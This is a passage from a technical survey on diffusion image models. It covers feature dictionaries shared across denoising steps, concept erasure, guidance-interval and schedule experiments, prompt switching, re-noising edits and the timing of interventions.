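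Lei and Yao tracked the five strongest features for each concept over 340 cases. In down.2.1, the block linked with composition, the average overlap between the current top five and the top five at the first step falls from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. The other three blocks show the same decline. By the end, roughly half of the leading features differ from those at the start.

The blocks' relative contributions also change. Down.2.1 remains the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share generally falls while the shares of the bottleneck and up.0.1 grow. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, leading features in down.2.1 are active early and then fade, while features in up.0.1 become active later. Lei and Yao interpret this as a handover from earlier to later blocks.

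Several parts of the method could contribute to this pattern. Even if the activations do not change, the $\phi$ terms can make a feature more active at late steps, and different constants for different blocks can make it appear to shift between blocks. The alignment loss also affects which features each block uses. The method divides each block's activations by one constant for the whole run, so if the updates from down.2.1 shrink relative to those of the other blocks, that block's share will fall even if every block represents the same concepts as before.

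Removing the $\phi$ terms changes one measure of stability only slightly. When Lei and Yao shifted the range of steps from which they selected a concept's top ten features, the overlap between the two selections was 0.720 without the terms and 0.735 with them. This suggests that the terms have a modest influence, but Lei and Yao do not report the drift or the shift between blocks with the terms removed. Some of the drift may be noise, since the top ten features for the same prompts overlap by only 0.525 between random seeds. That figure comes from a different comparison, so one can't subtract it from the drift.

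The shift between blocks has some independent support. Surkov and colleagues, using separate dictionaries without time-dependent terms, found that features of up.0.1 start to affect the image later in denoising than those of down.2.1. This is the same order that Lei and Yao found, although their result concerns the features' activity rather than their effects.

Lei and Yao also report that SharedSAE reconstructs activations better than four separate dictionaries trained on SDXL Turbo, explaining 60 percent of the variance instead of 51. This doesn't show that sharing a dictionary improves reconstruction, because the two methods reconstructed different activations. SharedSAE was tested on SDXL over 50 steps, and the Turbo dictionaries on SDXL Turbo in one step without guidance. The Turbo dictionary for down.2.1 explains 44 percent of the variance in this comparison, while the dictionary with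 20 active features that Surkov and colleagues trained for the same block explained 79 percent in their own tests. Such a large gap suggests that the settings differ in other ways as well.

### Removing concepts with shared features

The practical test of SharedSAE is concept erasure, which means preventing a model from drawing something. Lei and Yao choose features with a score from SAeUron. It compares a feature's average strength $\mu^+$ on prompts that contain the concept with its strength $\mu^-$ on matched prompts that do not:

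$$S_j = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(\frac{\mu_j^+(t)}{\sum_k \mu_k^+(t)} - \frac{\mu_j^-(t)}{\sum_k \mu_k^-(t)}\right).$$

They compute the score separately for each block, take the ten highest-ranked features and subtract them from the block's output during generation. On a standard set of 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector flagged 59 of the original images and one of the edited images. The best earlier method in the comparison left 16 flagged images. On a larger set of prompts, the detector flagged 139 images before editing and one afterwards. The detector also counts exposed feet, and the remaining detection was of a foot.

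These counts measure only detections, so they don't capture damage to the rest of the picture. Other examples show side effects. Removing a horse or motorcycle can leave a person in its place, often with the original object's shape or position. Removing a green truck left green in the background where the truck had been. One bottleneck feature responds to the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove one of these animals can affect the others.

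Styles are much harder to remove. For cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour, raising the number of features from 10 to 50 per block usually weakened the style without eliminating it. Choosing features using the same prompts that generated the test images worked considerably better. Lei and Yao conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right features, because a style is spread over light, colour, texture and composition.

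Erasure can succeed even if features do not keep their identity. The method chooses features again for each block and combines ten of them, so one can take over as another fades. The score also favours features that last. A feature that makes up 10 percent of the total strength for five of 50 steps, and is otherwise inactive, averages 1 percent, so it ranks below one that makes up 2 percent throughout. The erasure results therefore provide little evidence about brief features, which may still matter to the image.

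### How much depends on the dictionary

Without using a dictionary, Yeung and colleagues compared the bottleneck's activations across all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first 10 to 15 steps form one block of similar activations, and the remaining steps form another, in which activations differ mainly in scale, so most of the change in direction happens early. This supports reusing feature directions for much of the run, at least in this layer, and explains why a dictionary trained only on the first step may be less suitable than one trained on a later step.

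They also checked how well one activation, after rescaling, approximates those that follow it. The average squared error was 14 percent of the activation's squared size when they kept every tenth step, and 41 percent when they kept every 25th. So in this layer, small changes between neighbouring steps add up to large ones.

The training objective strongly affects whether a particular feature appears to last. ReSAE and the ordinary trajectory dictionary learn from the same activations, with equal numbers of features and the same sparsity. Most ReSAE features act at a single transition, while the ordinary dictionary's features spread over the run or act mainly at the start. Both descriptions are valid by their own measures, because ReSAE is trained to reduce errors in what is new and the ordinary dictionary to reduce errors in what is present. Whether features are found to be brief or persistent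 therefore depends partly on which errors the researcher chose to penalise.

The prompt-switch test favours ReSAE for identifying when something changes, because researchers know when the prompt switched, and the other dictionary almost always gives the same answer whenever the switch happens. No similar test with a known answer exists for a feature's meaning. Such a test would need content that researchers know is present throughout a run, so that they could check whether the same feature represents it at every step.

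Lei and Yao also give a formula for the effect of a feature whose direction is fixed. To a first approximation, if feature $j$ has direction $D_j$ and an experimenter changes its strength by $\Delta z_j$ in block $b$, the network's prediction of the noise changes by

$$\Delta\hat\epsilon \approx \sigma_b\,J_{b,t}\,D_j\,\Delta z_j .$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the block's scale, and the matrix $J_{b,t}$ describes how the rest of the network responds to small changes in the block's output. That response depends on the noise level, the prompt and the current image, and later steps carry the change through to the finished image. A shared dictionary therefore lets researchers compare steps using the same directions, but the effect of each direction can differ between steps.

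## How much control gains from knowing when to intervene

The same change to a diffusion model can have different effects at different denoising steps, so choosing when to intervene should give better control than intervening at every step. The clearest test comes from classifier-free guidance, which most samplers apply at a constant strength. On ImageNet, limiting guidance to middle noise levels improves the images substantially. In text-to-image models, the gain is less certain and depends on how quality is measured. Timing also matters for edits to layout and style, but few experiments compare a well-timed edit with one applied at every step that changes the image by the same amount.

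### Guidance at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, switched guidance off outside a chosen interval of noise levels. They replaced the constant scale $\kappa$ with

$$\kappa(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \kappa & \text{if } \sigma_{\text{lo}} < \sigma \le \sigma_{\text{hi}}, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

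where a scale of 1 means no guidance. For each model they searched for the best interval and scale, then compared the result with the best constant scale. The table covers a small and a large version of the EDM2 model and a diffusion transformer, DiT-XL/2, on ImageNet pictures 512 pixels wide. The DINOv2 distance works like FID but uses features from a different image-recognition network. Lower is better for both.

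| Model and measure | Best constant scale | Best interval of $\sigma$ | Scale inside it | Result, constant | Result, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, FID | 1.4 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 2.1 | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL, FID | 1.2 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| EDM2-XXL, DINOv2 distance | 1.7 | 0.60 to 5.00 | 2.9 | 33.09 | 29.16 |
| DiT-XL/2, FID | 1.5 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 2.5 | 3.04 | 2.40 |
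| DiT-XL/2, DINOv2 distance | 2.0 | 0.45 to 1.23 | 4.0 | 51.97 | 43.94 |

Limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels lowers FID by 21 to 25 percent. EDM2-XXL reaches its best FID with guidance at only 6 of 32 steps. The DINOv2 distance improves mainly because recall rises, meaning the images cover more of the real variety without becoming less realistic. The best interval seems to depend on the noise level and not on the number of steps already taken, since it stayed the same when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ran EDM2-S with 16 or 64 steps instead of 32.

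A small example shows why early guidance is harmful. Suppose the data are $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$, and a prompt fits only $-1$ and $3$. At very high noise, the ideal clean-image estimate is about 0 without the prompt and about 1 with it. With $\kappa = 6$, the guided estimate is about $0 + 6 \times (1 - 0) = 6$, which is beyond every data point. If a deterministic sampler uses this guidance until $\sigma = 10$ and then switches it off, about 31 percent of samples end at $-1$ instead of half. Guidance hardly matters at low noise. For a sample at 3 when $\sigma = 0.5$, the estimates with and without the prompt differ by less than 0.001. Guidance can only do harm with an ideal denoiser, so its benefit at middle noise levels must come from correcting a trained network's errors.

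*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) proves related results for prompts whose images form several Gaussian groups. Early guidance pulls samples towards a point beyond the average of all the groups, so fewer samples reach the rarer groups. In the middle of denoising, each rare group still has a region from which samples always reach it, however strong the guidance. Late guidance draws samples within a group closer together. Consistent with this, the paper's experiments show that strong early guidance makes whole images more alike. Strong late guidance reduces variation in fine detail, so it may matter more than FID suggests.

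Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried switching guidance on or off one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, which apparently builds up over consecutive steps. Researchers who edit features at single steps to find the best moment to intervene could make the same mistake.

### Guidance intervals in text-to-image models

For SDXL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval by eye. They applied a guidance scale of 16 between $\sigma = 0.28$ and $5.42$, which covers half of the 32 steps. Extending guidance to higher noise simplified the composition and oversaturated the colours, while lowering the upper limit too far made the scene convoluted. Raising the lower limit changed little. Unguided steps need one pass through the network instead of two, so generation was over 20 percent faster.

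Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, measured the effect on two transformers with captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs. They turned guidance off for the first and last tenth of denoising and raised its scale in between from 8.5 to 13.5 or 16, depending on the model. FID improved from 29.73 to 25.57 in the smaller model and from 31.11 to 24.95 in the larger, but CLIP similarity to the prompt fell slightly in both. The comparison gives the interval an advantage, because they tuned it but left the constant scale at a conventional value. Weak guidance also improves FID here. With no guidance, the larger model has an FID of 24.30, better than with the interval, but its images match the prompts much less well.

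In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) made a more controlled comparison in SDXL by giving every schedule about the same average guidance scale. They also learned a schedule that balances agreement with the prompt against distance from the original data distribution. LPIPS here measures how much images from the same prompt differ, so higher is better.

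| Average scale and measure | Constant | Interval | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, FID | 24.04 | 24.39 | 24.04 |
| 5, CLIP | 0.3570 | 0.3526 | 0.3578 |
| 5, LPIPS | 0.5961 | 0.6148 | 0.6065 |
| 9, FID | 26.07 | 26.80 | 25.38 |
| 9, CLIP | 0.3616 | 0.3574 | 0.3620 |
| 9, LPIPS | 0.6051 | 0.6168 | 0.6092 |

The interval produces more varied images but does worse than constant guidance on the other two measures. Equal averages are not a neutral basis for comparison, though, because an interval covering half the steps needs a scale of 17 to average 9, which may be higher than is useful. The learned schedule matches or slightly beats constant guidance on every measure. Lowering the constant scale from 9 to 5 improves FID by 2.03, almost three times as much as the learned schedule does at 9.

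The noise level at which guidance is applied still visibly affects the image. In example images, Chen and colleagues applied guidance only at high, middle or low noise. High-noise guidance changed the layout most, middle-noise guidance moved the image towards the prompt while keeping more of its structure, and low-noise guidance changed local details. For the prompt "a photo of four cups", strong constant guidance turned an ambiguous dark patch into a fifth cup early on, and later steps only sharpened it. With the learned schedule, which is weaker at the start, the patch faded and the final image had four cups.

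Most proposed schedules agree that guidance should start weakly, but they differ about the end. Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, found that simple schedules that rise throughout denoising consistently help. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) instead concentrates guidance at intermediate noise with

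$$\kappa(t) = 1 + C(\bar\kappa - 1)\,\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\beta(t)} .$$

Here $\bar\kappa$ is the nominal scale, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the weight on the image, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise and $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. The constant $C$ keeps the total guidance the same as with a constant scale. The numerator peaks where the noise is about 1.4 times as strong as the image, and dividing by $\beta(t)$, which is larger at high noise, moves the peak towards lower noise. A rising schedule and an interval can both work if, as the SDXL images suggest, late guidance has little effect on the overall picture.

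### Changing the prompt partway

Switching prompts during denoising shows when each part of the text has its effect. In an example from *AID* (2024), the prompt is "dog" for the first 5 of 25 steps and "car" for the rest, and the result is still a dog. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* removed the prompt after different numbers of steps and also concludes that the prompt acts mainly early in the run.

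*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) gets a more detailed result by changing the prompt for only one part of cross-attention. The key vectors determine which words each image position draws on, and the value vectors supply the content. The method computes the keys from the original prompt and the values from a changed one. In a picture of two balls on a street, replacing the word for the balls during a middle interval of denoising turns them into pyramids or mugs but keeps the layout and background. Changing the word again in the last interval alters the texture.

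These results seem to conflict, since a dog could not be turned into a car in one experiment, but a ball could be turned into a mug in the other. The shapes may partly explain this, because a ball and a mug fit into similar outlines while a dog and a car do not. Keeping the original keys also preserves the arrangement of the scene, which an ordinary change of prompt may disturb. The switch may also have happened at different noise levels in the two experiments.

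Some edits work better if they start late. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) changes lettering in images by replacing the keys and values in selected attention layers. In tests on DeepFloyd IF, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, it kept the original activations up to a chosen step and replaced them from there on. Starting later preserved more of the picture and made the lettering more accurate, up to an optimum step. Replacing the activations at every step was worse on both counts, so this is one of the clearer cases where timing helps.

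*Towards Generalized and Training-Free Text-Guided Semantic Manipulation* (2025) compares ways of spreading a fixed total amount of editing over the run. Its linear schedules use

$$w(t) = 2w_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad w(t) = 2w_0\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $T$ is the highest noise label. The first strengthens the edit as the noise falls, and the second weakens it. Rising schedules preserved the original scene better, and falling ones generally did worst, though in some cases a constant weight was preferable.

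Other methods use this order to decide when the network receives each part of a prompt. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) gives the network the objects first, then the relations between them, then attributes such as colour. It adds the attributes when the cross-attention output stops changing much between steps. It doesn't choose the steps separately for each image because that would take too much computation.

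*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) has a cheaper way to adapt to each image. It measures how much the clean-image estimate changes at step $k$,

$$D_k = \lVert \hat{x}_0^{(k)} - \hat{x}_0^{(k-1)} \rVert^2,$$

and switches to the standard text representation at the first step where $D_k$ stops growing. The sampler computes these estimates anyway, so the check costs almost nothing. However, $D_k$ also depends on how far the noise level falls in one step, so the rule could pick a different moment if the sampler spaced its steps differently.

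### Editing by adding noise back

A user can also edit an existing picture by adding noise to it and denoising it with a new prompt, which is called partial re-noising. This is the noise-and-denoise experiment from the study of critical windows, but with a different prompt during denoising. Image-editing programs often label the amount of noise "strength". More noise makes the result follow the new prompt better but preserves less of the original.

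The four points $-11$, $-9$, $9$ and $11$ illustrate the trade-off. The sign represents the layout, and the size represents the style. The original image is $11$, and the new prompt favours size 9 over size 11 by 20 to 1 but favours neither sign. The table gives the results of adding noise $\sigma$ to the original and denoising with an ideal random sampler.

| Added noise $\sigma$ | Style changes to 9 | Layout stays positive |
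|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between $\sigma = 2$ and $5$, the edit nearly always succeeds and the layout survives. This range is the plateau between the two critical windows, where the noise hides the style but not the layout. The theorem of Li and colleagues thus gives a way to choose a noise level that is high enough to hide what should change but low enough to leave what should stay visible. If the two properties disappear at similar noise levels, no setting can change one reliably and preserve the other.

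The example also shows why partial re-noising is poor at moving objects. Changing the sign requires $\sigma$ of 10 or more, and noise at that level also hides the original style. A feature edit early in denoising has the same problem to a lesser extent, because all the finer detail forms after it.

The trade-off depends partly on how incompatible the original image is with the new prompt. If no image that fits the prompt resembled the original, an ideal denoiser would make the change after even the slightest noise. A trained network probably wouldn't, because it is trained on images with matching captions, so a nearly clean image with a contradictory prompt is an unusual input.

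### Suppressing content and detecting it early

There is little evidence on when to intervene to remove a concept. Lei and Yao almost eliminated detections of nudity by subtracting SharedSAE features, but their counts are not broken down by the range of steps edited. The negative prompt, an established method, replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of what the image should avoid. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) lets the negative prompt change up to three times during 50 steps, with the changes chosen for each request. Such a schedule could oppose an unwanted object while the composition forms and an unwanted texture later, instead of opposing both throughout.

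Detection offers a different benefit, because a service that recognises a problem after the first steps can stop before it has produced an image. Memorisation, in which a network reproduces a particular training picture when it receives a certain prompt, should be easy to notice at this point. For a memorised prompt, the first clean-image estimate should already resemble the training picture instead of a blurry average. A detector can measure

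$$m = \lVert D(x_t, c) - D(x_t, \varnothing) \rVert ,$$

the distance between the estimates with and without the prompt. In the example with data at $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$, this distance at very high noise is about 1 for the prompt that fits $-1$ and $3$, and about 3 for a prompt that always produces 3. The sampler already computes both estimates for guidance, so the test adds no passes through the network. A large distance is not proof of memorisation, since a prompt for a national flag also allows little variation. Checking whether several different noises lead to nearly the same estimate has the same weakness, so a flagged prompt still needs a comparison with the training data.

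Unwanted content that is not memorised is harder to identify at the first step. Tinaz and colleagues could read only a rough layout from the first pass, and with a random sampler some of the outcome depends on noise not yet drawn. Waiting until a fifth of the run is complete makes predictions of prompt match much more reliable, as the early-quality probes showed, but saves less computation. Any early check that stops generation must also avoid rejecting many images that would have turned out well.

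### A worked example

Suppose a user wants to move a dog to the left side of a picture, give the whole picture a watercolour look and then make the grass coarser. They could base a starting plan for a 50-step run on the stages that Tinaz and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Edit | Steps | What to do | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the dog | 1 to 20 | Add dog features on the left and subtract them elsewhere | Position of the dog in the clean-image estimate after step 20 | The dog stays put, a second dog appears or the scene breaks up |
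| Add the watercolour look | 21 to 40 | Add one style feature everywhere | CLIP similarity to "watercolour", and overlap of the dog's outline with its outline after step 20 | The style does not appear, or the dog changes shape or place |
| Coarsen the grass | 41 to 50 | Add a texture feature within the grass | Strength of fine patterns in the grass, and LPIPS in the rest of the image | Nothing visible changes, or artefacts spread beyond the grass |

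The user first generates the picture without edits, from the same noise, for comparison. The sampler should save its state after steps 20 and 40, so that a failed edit does not require starting over. If the dog has not moved by step 20, the user should go back to step 1 and try a different strength. Pushing harder after step 20 is more likely to turn another object into a second dog, as when a tea cup became a book in one of the middle-stage edits. If the watercolour feature shifts the dog's outline, it was applied too early or too strongly.

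The last edit is the least certain to work, because late feature edits in Stable Diffusion v1.4 changed only minor details. An alternative is to add a low level of noise to only the grass in the finished picture and denoise it again.

The boundaries at steps 20 and 40 are only guesses for another model. To find better ones, the user can start the dog edit at step 1, 5, 10 and so on, and note the latest start that still moves the dog. The user can also run each edit at all 50 steps, adjusting its strength until its LPIPS matches the timed version's. If the two versions work equally well, timing does not improve that edit.

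Checking partial results can save a lot of computation. Suppose each attempt at an edit has an 80% chance of success. With saved states, the three edits take an average of $50/0.8$, or about 63 steps. If the user sees only the finished picture and has to repeat the whole run whenever any edit fails, the average is $50/0.8^3$, or about 98 steps.

### Control in a single pass

A one-step model has no intermediate noisy image to check, but it still allows several kinds of control. Feature edits work in a single pass, as Surkov and colleagues showed in SDXL Turbo, and so do adapters trained on the teacher. A user can also choose the starting noise. Given a score $R$ for how well an image meets some goal, such as its CLIP similarity to a prompt, noise optimisation repeatedly adjusts the noise $z$ in the direction that raises the score of the image $G(z)$:

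$$z' = z + \eta\,\nabla_z R(G(z)), \qquad z \leftarrow \sqrt{d}\;\frac{z'}{\lVert z' \rVert} .$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The second formula resets the length of $z$ to about $\sqrt{d}$, the typical length of random noise with $d$ numbers, because the network was not trained on much weaker or stronger noise. Computing the gradient requires tracing the calculation back through one pass of the network, compared with 100 passes for a 50-step sampler with guidance.

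Gradients help less with choices between separate alternatives. For the perfect one-step student in the two-point example, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump between $-1$ and $+1$, so it doesn't show which direction to move. A real network is smoother, but a goal such as "put the dog in the other corner" could still give little useful gradient. Trying many noises avoids the problem. If the dog lands in the desired quarter of the image a quarter of the time, ten random noises include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94 percent. Ban and Wang's experiments suggest a more direct method, pasting in a patch of noise that tends to produce an object. They used many-step models, and the patch may work less well in a student that responds less to its noise.

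A one-step method has only one step, but it can still choose which layer to change. In SDXL Turbo, a user could add features to the "composition" block to change which objects appear, and to the later "style" block to change colour and texture, in the same pass. The STRIDE method of Yadav and colleagues already changes only the early layers of one-step FLUX-schnell to get more varied images. Choosing the layer may separate layout from style less well than choosing the step in a many-step model, because the roles of the blocks overlap. A fair test would make the same layout and style edits with each method and compare the results at equal LPIPS.

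Some students can take extra steps. A consistency model trained over the whole range of noise levels can turn noise into an image, add some noise back and produce a revised image with a new prompt. This lets the user inspect the first image and correct it, as with partial re-noising. Four-step students also allow this, but only at the noise levels they were trained on, and their first output usually already determines the layout. A student trained only on pure noise cannot reliably take a second step.

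Unlike the many-step model, the one-step model can't keep a good layout while retrying the style, because each retry generates the whole image again. Retrying still takes little computation. If the three edits in the worked example each succeeded four times in five within a single pass, getting all three together would take about two passes on average. Even at a 30 percent success rate for each, the average would be 37 passes, compared with about 125 for the many-step procedure with guidance. The comparison assumes that the edits succeed independently and that the user doesn't need to preserve one particular scene.

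It may also be possible to inspect activations within a pass, because layers compute one after another. In a one-step transformer, a program could pause after a block, apply the output-head readout, and change the activations before the remaining blocks run. This would work only if the picture read out at that block predicted the final layout, and the readouts of Asiimwe and colleagues do not establish that it does.

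### When acting at every step works as well

Many edits work without being timed. Surkov and colleagues added features at all 25 steps of SDXL and got recognisable changes. An edit may do no harm at the steps where it has no effect, so applying it throughout can be simpler than finding the steps where it works. Timing matters more when an edit damages the image if applied at the wrong steps, as guidance does early on, or when the user wants to preserve something that has already formed.

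The best interval is also hard to know in advance. Even within one model, it depends on the measure. For EDM2-XXL, the interval with the best FID ends at $\sigma = 1.61$, while the one with the best DINOv2 distance extends to 5.00. Wang and colleagues found that schedules tuned for one model and task do not generalise to others. The schedules that Pokle and colleagues learned vary widely between prompts, and their scheduler must be retrained for each model. Changing the noise schedule can also require redefining the interval. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026), which gives each image its own noise schedule, specifies the interval by position in the run instead of by signal-to-noise ratio.

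Adapting the schedule to each image has brought only small gains so far. When Pokle and colleagues gave their scheduler the current noisy image as well as the prompt and the time, CLIP similarity in the smaller model rose from 0.3037 to 0.3048, while FID worsened from 26.91 to 31.31. Their training rewards CLIP similarity directly, so the small rise is weak evidence of better images.

Conclusions about when to edit style can depend on whether one accounts for how much the whole image changes. In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments, edits in the middle of denoising gained over three times as much CLIP similarity as those at the end, but they also changed the images over three times as much, as measured by LPIPS. The gain per unit of LPIPS was about 0.055 in the middle and 0.053 at the end. Stronger late edits might not keep this ratio, since late edits in the published examples changed only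 texture even at high strength. Early edits gained only 0.011 per unit, so unequal distortion is much less likely to explain their disadvantage.
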